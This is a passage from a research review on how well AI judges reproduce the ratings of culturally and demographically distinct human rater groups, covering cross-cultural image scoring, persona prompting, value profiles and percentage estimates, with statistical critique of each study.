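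Five Americans and five mainland Chinese raters scored every image. All ten were 24 to 30 years old, knew both cultures well and came from social media groups linked to universities. Raters within each pool largely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese raters, compared with 0.20 for the DICES raters. But the two pools' average scores were slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.12) and differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points on Chinese food. The raters agreed about which country each image represented, so they were not simply confused about what they saw.

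The negative correlation arises mainly because each pool scored its own culture's images higher. The American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within a single type of image, such as Chinese food, the two pools' scores had weak positive correlations, from 0.04 to 0.39. The same preference raises the alphas, because five people who all score American images higher will agree on much of the ranking even if they disagree about which American meal looks best. The team chose images likely to divide people, so −0.12 is not an estimate of how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

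### What a pooled average hides

Suppose the American raters give an image an average score of 2 and the Chinese raters give it an average of 4. A study that merged the two pools would use a reference score of 3.

| Judge's score | Error against the pooled average | Error against the American pool | Error against the Chinese pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

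The judge that gives a 3 matches the pooled average exactly but is a point away from both groups, and perhaps from every person in the study. Averaging the two groups' errors doesn't help either, because any score from 2 to 4 gives an average error of 1. Only the two separate errors show which group the judge matches, and Lee and colleagues recommend reporting both.

### Generous scores and a Chinese lean

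The six judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from the US, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from China. Each judge scored every image under ten versions of the prompt, in English or Chinese. In four versions, the judge was instructed to answer as an American, and in another four as a Chinese person. The table shows the average distance between a judge's score and each pool's average score.

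| Images | Error against the American pool | Error against the Chinese pool | Distance between the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| All | 1.367 | 1.029 | 1.77 |

Overall, the judges were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters, but this came entirely from the Chinese images, especially those of food and fashion. On American images, the judges were slightly closer to the American raters.

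Lee and colleagues attribute this to two failures. The first is a calibration failure, in which judges rarely give low scores. The American pool's average was 2 or lower for 213 images, about a third of the total, but each judge scored that low only 6% to 16% of the time. Even on those 213 images, the judges gave a 1 or 2 at most 24% of the time. The second is an orientation failure, in which judges still lean towards one pool's norm after the calibration failure has been partly corrected.

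The first failure can make a judge with no cultural preference appear to lean toward the Chinese raters. Chinese raters gave higher scores than American raters on most of the contested images, so a judge that gave every image a 4 would usually be closer to the Chinese scores. If Lee and colleagues had chosen images that Americans usually scored higher, the same judge would have appeared to lean toward the Americans. They acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on their choice of images.

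One of their own results fits this explanation. Across images, the judges' lean towards the Chinese pool had a correlation of −0.72 with the American average minus the Chinese average. They rightly present this as evidence that the lean is not random noise. But a judge that gave every image a 5 would produce a correlation of exactly −1, because it would always be nearer to whichever pool scored the image higher.

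Their check with real photographs also suggests that the direction of the lean depends on the images. On 30 pairs of photographs, the judges leaned towards the Chinese pool by 0.18 points on Chinese images and towards the American pool by 0.39 points on American ones. The average across the two leans slightly towards the American pool.

The evidence for the second failure is weaker. Lee and colleagues rely mainly on the fact that the Chinese lean on Chinese images persisted when they told the judges to answer as Americans. But those instructions left most of the generosity in place. Even the most effective ones raised the share of low scores on the 213 images to only 22% to 27%, so the lean could reflect what remained of the first failure. The correlations are stronger evidence because overall generosity doesn't affect them, and they were higher with the Chinese pool for all six judges. However,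 the judges scored American images 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, which is a smaller version of the American pool's preference. A benchmark would separate the two failures more cleanly if it had equal numbers of images on which each pool was more generous, by similar amounts.

A judge's country of origin made little difference. On Chinese images, the Chinese-made judges had an average error of 0.88 against the Chinese pool and 1.92 against the American one, while the American-made judges had average errors of 1.00 and 1.74. Across all images, the lean towards the Chinese pool was about 0.10 points smaller for American-made judges. Lee and colleagues call this effect small but robust (p < 0.001), though it disappears when they use correlations instead of errors. The p-value accounts for variation between images but not between models, and with three judges from each country, one unusual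 model could account for much of the difference.

### Cultural personas and example ratings

A persona is an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person. The short version specified the view of "a typical American person" or its Chinese equivalent. The long version copied the raters' profile, including their age range and the social media they used. Adding this detail or translating the prompt changed almost nothing.

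The personas did affect the judges' scores. When the persona matched the culture in the image, the judges' average error against that culture's raters was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges' scores stayed closer to the Chinese raters' scores whichever persona they had, and only Llama 4 Scout's became closer to the American raters'. On the Chinese food that Americans liked least, even the strongest American persona left the judges' scores more than a point too high.

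Lee and colleagues also report the smallest error that any combination of judge and prompt achieved, which was 1.26 in matching Americans' scores for Chinese images and 0.96 in matching Chinese raters' scores for American images. They take this as a sign of a remaining asymmetry between the cultures. But the two pools of raters were also further apart on Chinese images. The errors are 58% and 70% of the distance between the pools, so by that measure the judges were better at adopting the American view of Chinese images than the Chinese view of American images.

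The team then began each prompt with five other images and the scores that one pool had given them, one for each point on the scale. These examples neither got the judges to use the whole scale nor showed them whose taste to follow. On Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges moved slightly further from the American pool and closer to the Chinese one, even when the examples came from American raters.

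To compare these effects, Lee and colleagues put each score on a scale where −1 is the Chinese raters' average and +1 is the American raters' average. On Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35 without examples and between −0.40 and −0.44 with them. For the invented image that Americans score 2 and Chinese raters score 4, that means scores of 3.35 and about 3.4. American personas alone moved the judges to −0.20, or a score of 3.2, but adding examples moved them back to between −0.30 and −0.37.

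Five examples may be too few to show a judge what raters like. A rating of 1 for a picture of a meal doesn't show whether the rater disliked the cuisine, the dish or the way it was served. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that hundreds of examples, or training on a pool's ratings, would work better.

### Stories about five African communities

In *Jury Duty*, both pools rated the same images. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people from five African communities to rate stories about their own community. Language models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, about 40 per community. The stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique were in Portuguese, and the rest were in English.

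Nineteen people scored, from 0 to 100, how well the stories fitted the community's life. Five AI judges used the same scoring guide, and the team averaged three runs of each judge. Agreement between raters is reported as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Community | Raters | Agreement, single raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation of the judges with that average | Judges' mean score minus raters' |
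|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

For AmaXhosa, four judges had correlations of 0.26 to 0.33, and a small Qwen model reached 0.40. Noisy reference scores can't explain results this low. A judge's correlation with an average score can hardly exceed the square root of that average's reliability, which is 0.88 for AmaXhosa and 0.95 for Luo. The two AmaXhosa raters also agreed with each other as well as any two Luo raters did.

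Chance in the choice of stories doesn't explain the gap either. With 40 stories, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.58, and one of 0.89 has an interval of 0.80 to 0.94. But these intervals don't account for chance in the choice of raters. The AmaXhosa scores came from two women aged 25 to 29, and two older men might have given rankings closer to the judges' or further from them.

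The Xichangana correlations are less informative because the raters gave nearly all the stories similar low scores, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. The average scores are more informative. The raters' mean was 24.5, which the scoring guide describes as weak or generic use of cultural details. All five judges averaged between 60 and 70, around the level for stories that use most details meaningfully.

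Some of the raters' objections depended on local knowledge. One objection was that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian, and one rater explained that wearing a hat to a hospital consultation is disrespectful. Judges may overrate superficial details. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Kikuyu raters complained that a local name was "thrown in" to an otherwise generic story. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of texts adapted for Indian readers, found that two AI judges scored cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than people did, and suggests that the judges overvalued simple changes such as swapped names.

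All five judges scored the Kikuyu stories lower than the raters did, so judges are not always too generous. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every judge's scores would therefore bring them closer to the raters' scores in one community and further away in another. Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking judges separately in each community. Because each community read different stories, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the communities' standards. The four Xichangana raters may have been strict, the stories they read may have been worse, or both.

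### Cultural errors in four countries

*JuICE* (2026) asks raters and judges to find specific errors instead of giving scores. It contains 1,050 responses from language models to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two AI judges marked passages in each response as culturally or linguistically wrong. Native speakers then checked the errors found by the judges and by one another, and an error stayed in the benchmark only if everyone who checked it agreed.

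Some of the 7,470 errors are plain mistakes, such as a university course that doesn't exist. Others, which *JuICE* calls thick errors, need more interpretation. One response described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits.

The second column of the table shows how often one native speaker confirmed an error that the other had found. The last column gives the F1 score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's findings that match a confirmed error, and recall R is the share of confirmed errors that the judge finds.

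| Country and language | Errors confirmed by the other rater | Share of thick errors | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, English | 64% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 38% | 0.45 |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Indonesia, English | 76% | 45% | 0.48 |
| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 42% | 0.48 |
| South Korea, English | 82% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 36% | 0.62 |

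The judge did worst on American responses and best on Bengali ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it knew American culture best. Differences between the sets of responses probably explain much of this. The American responses had the highest share of thick errors, which were harder for judges to find and for people to agree on. The Bengali responses had nearly three times as many confirmed errors overall, so a passage the judge marked there was more likely to contain one. *JuICE* warns against treating these scores as a measure of how well judges understand each culture.

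Confirmation is also an easier test than independent agreement, because the second person saw the first person's finding and explanation. Raters confirmed 84% to 93% of the errors reported by the two AI judges, a higher rate than for each other's findings in every setting. The AI judges' findings included more plain mistakes, which are easier to verify. Fluent explanations may also have persuaded some raters, as GPT-4's explanations did when MT-Bench labellers reconsidered their votes. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on errors that people had found themselves.

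The four panels also differed in gender and age. Nine of the ten Korean raters were women, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men. Most of the raters in Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh were under 25, compared with four of the ten Americans. A gap between the Korean and Bangladeshi results could therefore reflect gender as well as culture.

### One to five raters per country

AI judges often agree best with raters who agree among themselves. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) had five people in each of 12 countries read short dialogues and decide whether an AI system showed a fault such as flattery or political bias. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of the 11 questions. The four AI judges tested matched the majority best in the countries where raters agreed with each other most, such as Nigeria. Some of the differences between majorities are probably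 due to chance, because each country had only five raters. The dialogues also differed between countries, because they were adapted to each setting.

AI judges' agreement with people can vary between communities even when questions have correct answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, people agreed with each other on whether an answer was right at a kappa of 0.80, and judges agreed with people about as well overall. But the judges' agreement with people ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. This range could arise without any difference in values, because answers in some languages may be harder to mark.

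*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) validated its safety judges against only one native speaker per country, each of whom had lived there for at least 15 years and held a bachelor's degree. Such a rater can catch a judge's misunderstandings of local law or custom, but one rater's labels can't show how much people in the country disagree.

These panels are much smaller than the large cross-national preference datasets, but hiring more people of the same kind would not always help. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ratings of the five Americans in VOIR DIRE should already correlate at about 0.98 with those of a very large pool of similar people, and those of the Chinese raters at about 0.97. Older people, or people who know only one of the two cultures, could still have different averages. A developer with money for five more raters per country would learn more by recruiting them from those groups.

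## Prompting a judge to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting raters from every group is slow and expensive, so some researchers try sociodemographic prompting instead. They tell the judge to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, education or politics, and hope it will reproduce the labels of people who fit that description. Cultural personas worked only partly for images, and the results for text are also mixed.

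### A profile and its effect

In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, the prompt opens with a profile, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", and may add a second trait, such as age. It then asks how offensive a Reddit comment is and lists five answers, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). The unprompted version is the same without the profile. The team compared both sets of answer probabilities with the labels of raters who fitted the profile. The effect of the profile is the change in the similarity score:

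Δs = s(judge with profile, group) − s(judge without profile, group)

A positive value means that the profile moved the judge closer to the group it named.

For the comment about religious men telling women what to do with their bodies, Llama 70B without a profile scored 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women. A male profile raised its score with the men to 0.91, but a female profile raised its score with the women only to 0.67. The second gain was small because the female profile led the model to put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen.

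### Gains for White raters, losses for Black raters

On average, profiles made almost no difference to the 12 instruction-tuned judges. Five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. But profiles moved the judges slightly closer to White raters and men, and further from women, Asian raters and especially Black raters (Δs = −0.033). Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minority groups. This conclusion fits the results for race better than those for education, where the high-school profile helped and the graduate-degree profile hurt.

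The losses were largest on offensiveness. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the average for all raters, and how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned judges' average rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Group's actual difference | Shift in the judges' ratings | Δs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
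| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |

The Black profile shifted the judges' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The female profile also shifted them, even though women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's. The team interprets both results as stereotyping, with the judges exaggerating a real difference in the first case and inventing one in the second.

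Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss for Black raters, though. A judge that started at the overall average would be 0.052 below them, and a shift of 0.080 would bring it closer, to 0.028 above them, so the starting point must matter too. If a judge already rates comments higher than Black raters do, raising its ratings by 0.080 lowers s by about the same amount. The measured loss was 0.074, so the judges were probably too harsh before they received a profile.

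The results for politeness support this explanation. Without a profile, the judges' average politeness rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Most profiles raised the judges' ratings and so improved the match, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the same direction as the group's own difference from the average. The Asian profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.029 and did not worsen the match, even though Asian raters scored emails 0.027 below the average.

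Small negative values of Δs call for some caution, because when a group has only one rater per text, s can fall even if the profile is perfect. In an invented example, 30% of all raters and 40% of Black raters give a comment the top rating, and everyone else gives it the lowest. A judge that reproduced the overall split would score 0.54 on average against one randomly chosen Black rater, while a judge that reproduced the Black raters' split would score 0.52. This effect is too small to explain a loss of 0.074, but it could explain some of the smaller losses.

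Larger judges matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did (the correlation between size and Δs was 0.016). Rewriting the profile as an interview in which the judge describes itself in the first person lowered the average effect on instruction-tuned judges by a further 0.020, and the effect was negative for all 16 groups.

Base models responded better to profiles. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group, so the team suspects that instruction tuning is a source of the uneven results. But the average gain was only 0.014, and instruction-tuned judges were already 0.077 ahead without profiles. Much of the base models' gain on offensiveness also seems to come from a general correction, since they had rated comments too harshly and most profiles lowered their ratings. The Black profile raised ratings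 by just 0.005, a tenth of the actual difference.

### Political personas in content moderation

Personas can also change which posts a judge flags while barely changing its accuracy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme results, then had the model label posts or memes as hateful or not while playing each one.

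On 10,000 posts about various identity groups, Qwen2.5 32B was correct 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy hardly changed either, but it labelled 36.7% of the posts hateful when prompted to answer as a left-wing libertarian and 31.5% when prompted to answer as a right-wing authoritarian. The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that Llama 3.1 70B labelled hateful.

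| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of persona flagged attacks on their own side more often. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts regardless of the target. Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, says in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that larger models tend to internalise ideological framings. The evidence for an effect of model size is thin, because the political comparison included only three models, and only two were from the same family.

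A persona's answers to the political test helped predict its labels, but the study doesn't show whether actual liberals and conservatives would label the posts the same way. Civelli and colleagues compared the personas with the datasets' labels and with one another, but not with raters whose politics were known. Experiments on people have found signs that partisans favour their own side, so real raters plausibly lean the same way as the personas, but the models may exaggerate the effect. All the political posts were labelled hateful in the dataset, so the results don't show how often each persona would flag harmless criticism.

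A platform that added personas to make its labels more varied could easily miss such a shift if it checked only overall accuracy. To detect it, the platform would need to break the results down by the target of the post.

### Reward models barely respond

Elle tested three kinds of profile on reward models answering opinion polls: a first-person description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the trait with the answer supplied. None reliably improved the match with the group, and most reward models matched the group better without a profile. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148.

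Profiles also made two of the five tested models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely. The models may treat a profile as background information about the user instead of an instruction about whose view to take. Newer reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring might respond differently.

### Where profiles improved accuracy

Hu and Collier found that describing individual raters in the prompt modestly improved models' predictions of their labels. They had six models predict 600 sampled labels from each of four datasets, with and without the description. The table shows the average error in scale points on two of the datasets. The descriptions for the second dataset in the table included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

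| Model | Sap and colleagues' posts: without, with | Large toxicity collection: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80, 0.82 | 1.12, 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 1.70, 0.91 | 1.51, 1.01 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.33, 1.22 | 1.70, 1.45 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.90, 0.88 | 1.09, 0.90 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 0.84, 0.84 | 1.16, 0.92 |

Across the six models, the average error on Sap and colleagues' posts fell by 0.14 points. Nearly all of that came from the base version of Llama 2, and without it the average improvement was 0.01 points. GPT-4, the strongest model, got slightly worse on both datasets.

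The improvement on the toxicity collection was more widespread, but the models got no better at predicting how labels differed from one another. The share of variance their predictions explained fell by 0.01 on average. The descriptions therefore seem mainly to have moved the models' ratings closer to the general level of people's ratings, as profiles did for politeness in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests.

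The strongest evidence for profiles comes from a dataset of ironic and sincere posts labelled by people in five English-speaking countries. With profiles, GPT-4's kappa with individual raters rose from 0.12 to 0.20, and the open model Tulu 2 70B's rose from 0.20 to 0.27, but GPT-3.5's fell from 0.18 to 0.14. Across the datasets, profiles helped most on texts where many raters disagreed, but only slightly.

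Hu and Collier also tested profiles on survey questions and found that they helped more when personal characteristics better predicted people's answers. The strongest 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the actual answers could explain. A profile can therefore work well when party or religion largely determines the answer, but such characteristics have less influence in most labelling tasks.

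Other tests with full demographic profiles were less encouraging. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the profiles often failed to improve GPT-4o and Llama models' labels for sexist tweets and sometimes made them worse. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Llama 2 13B imitated six people who had labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech, three of them Muslims or migrants and three of them researchers from Western backgrounds. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 among the people and 0.58 to 0.81 among the personas, depending on how much randomness the team allowed. The labels from the persona of a male Muslim migrant came closest to those of two of the Western researchers. Some of the mismatch may come from the wording of the prompt, since the published sample asks whether a tweet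 expresses hate towards Brexit rather than whether it is hateful.

### Past labels and values

A rater's own labels carry more information than a demographic profile. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, gave a model some of a person's past ratings and had it write a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. They trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from this profile. For comparison, they trained versions that received the past ratings, the rater's demographics or nothing about the rater. They tested every version on raters who were not in the training data.

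They measured how much each kind of information helped by

I = H(rating given text) − H(rating given text and rater information)

where H is the average of −log p, and p is the probability that the model gave to the rating the person actually chose. If knowing something about a rater raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the gain is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18.

On the four datasets with enough ratings for firm conclusions, raters' past ratings helped most in predicting their answers. The best value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings, in a form that people can read and edit. Demographics added little in the datasets that recorded them, except for the opinion polls in OpinionQA, where political party was a strong predictor. The model had learned from thousands of real ratings, so stereotypes it picked up elsewhere probably don't explain the weak results. The demographics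 themselves seem to contain little usable information, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into groups by value profile. In the DICES safety ratings, two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about raters, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. Groups based on values predicted ratings better than the best demographic groupings of similar size.

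This method needs some labels from every rater, so it can extend a panel's judgments to new texts but can't replace the panel. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking raters to state their values in a questionnaire instead. That would be cheaper than collecting many labels, but their main results come from values inferred from ratings.

### Asking for a percentage

A researcher can ask a judge what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, instead of telling it to answer as a woman. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this on 120 comments, each rated by about 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. Other people also estimated the percentages. For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate on average than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

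They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the group's actual percentage. For the average of k estimates, it is

MSE = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

where bias is the error that all the estimates share, V is how much individual estimates vary, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. More estimates reduce only the last term. A model's estimates vary little, so it has an advantage when k is small. People catch up as k grows if their shared errors are smaller.

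For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, which is a low standard. If half of all women would call a comment toxic, the average of k yes-or-no labels has a mean squared error of 0.25/k. The average of three to five labels would then typically differ from the true share by 22 to 29 percentage points, and a model that matched its accuracy could be off by about as much.

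A low error also doesn't show that the model knows how groups differ, because an estimate for the general public would be fairly accurate for most groups. Amin and colleagues therefore calculated the difference between two groups' percentages for each comment and correlated the estimated differences with the actual ones. For women and men, the best model's correlation was 0.34. The correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own gender's answers and 0.35 for people estimating the other gender's, so models and people did about equally well. For men and non-binary people, estimates from members of each group had a correlation of 0.31, significantly better than most of the models.

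The models' errors on DICES conversations were usually larger for narrow groups, such as college-educated Black or Latina women, than for broad ones. Part of this increase is noise, because the percentages for narrow groups are based on fewer raters. But many models did no worse on Gen Z men with a high school education or less than on Gen Z as a whole.

Models were sometimes less accurate when they reasoned before answering. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment saying that men are trash. It estimated that 42% of non-binary people would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model decides whether the comment meets a definition instead of estimating how people would react to it.

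### When a prompt can replace raters

A model's estimate is most useful when a developer needs a rough average for a large group and could otherwise afford only a few labels per text. It is a poor replacement for human raters when the developer wants to find out how groups differ. The evidence for telling a judge to answer as a group member is even weaker, at least for instruction-tuned judges rating offensiveness.

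A developer can check either method on a sample before relying on it. If there are 10,000 comments to label, 20 members of the group could each rate the same 100, which takes 2,000 labels instead of 200,000. The developer would then compare these ratings with the judge's labels, both with and without a profile, and with its estimates for the group and for the general public. If the estimate for the group is no closer to the ratings than the estimate for the public, naming the group has not made the estimate more accurate. The sample should include texts on which the group is likely to differ from others, since a random sample may contain few of them.

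This check still requires recruiting people, which is hardest for small groups, and the models are also least reliable for those groups. But it is often possible to recruit a modest number. Amin and colleagues recruited 97 non-binary Americans through Prolific, enough to find a weakness in the models that the average error had hidden. They also point out that people affected by high-stakes decisions may have a right to take part in them, even if a model could predict their average answer.
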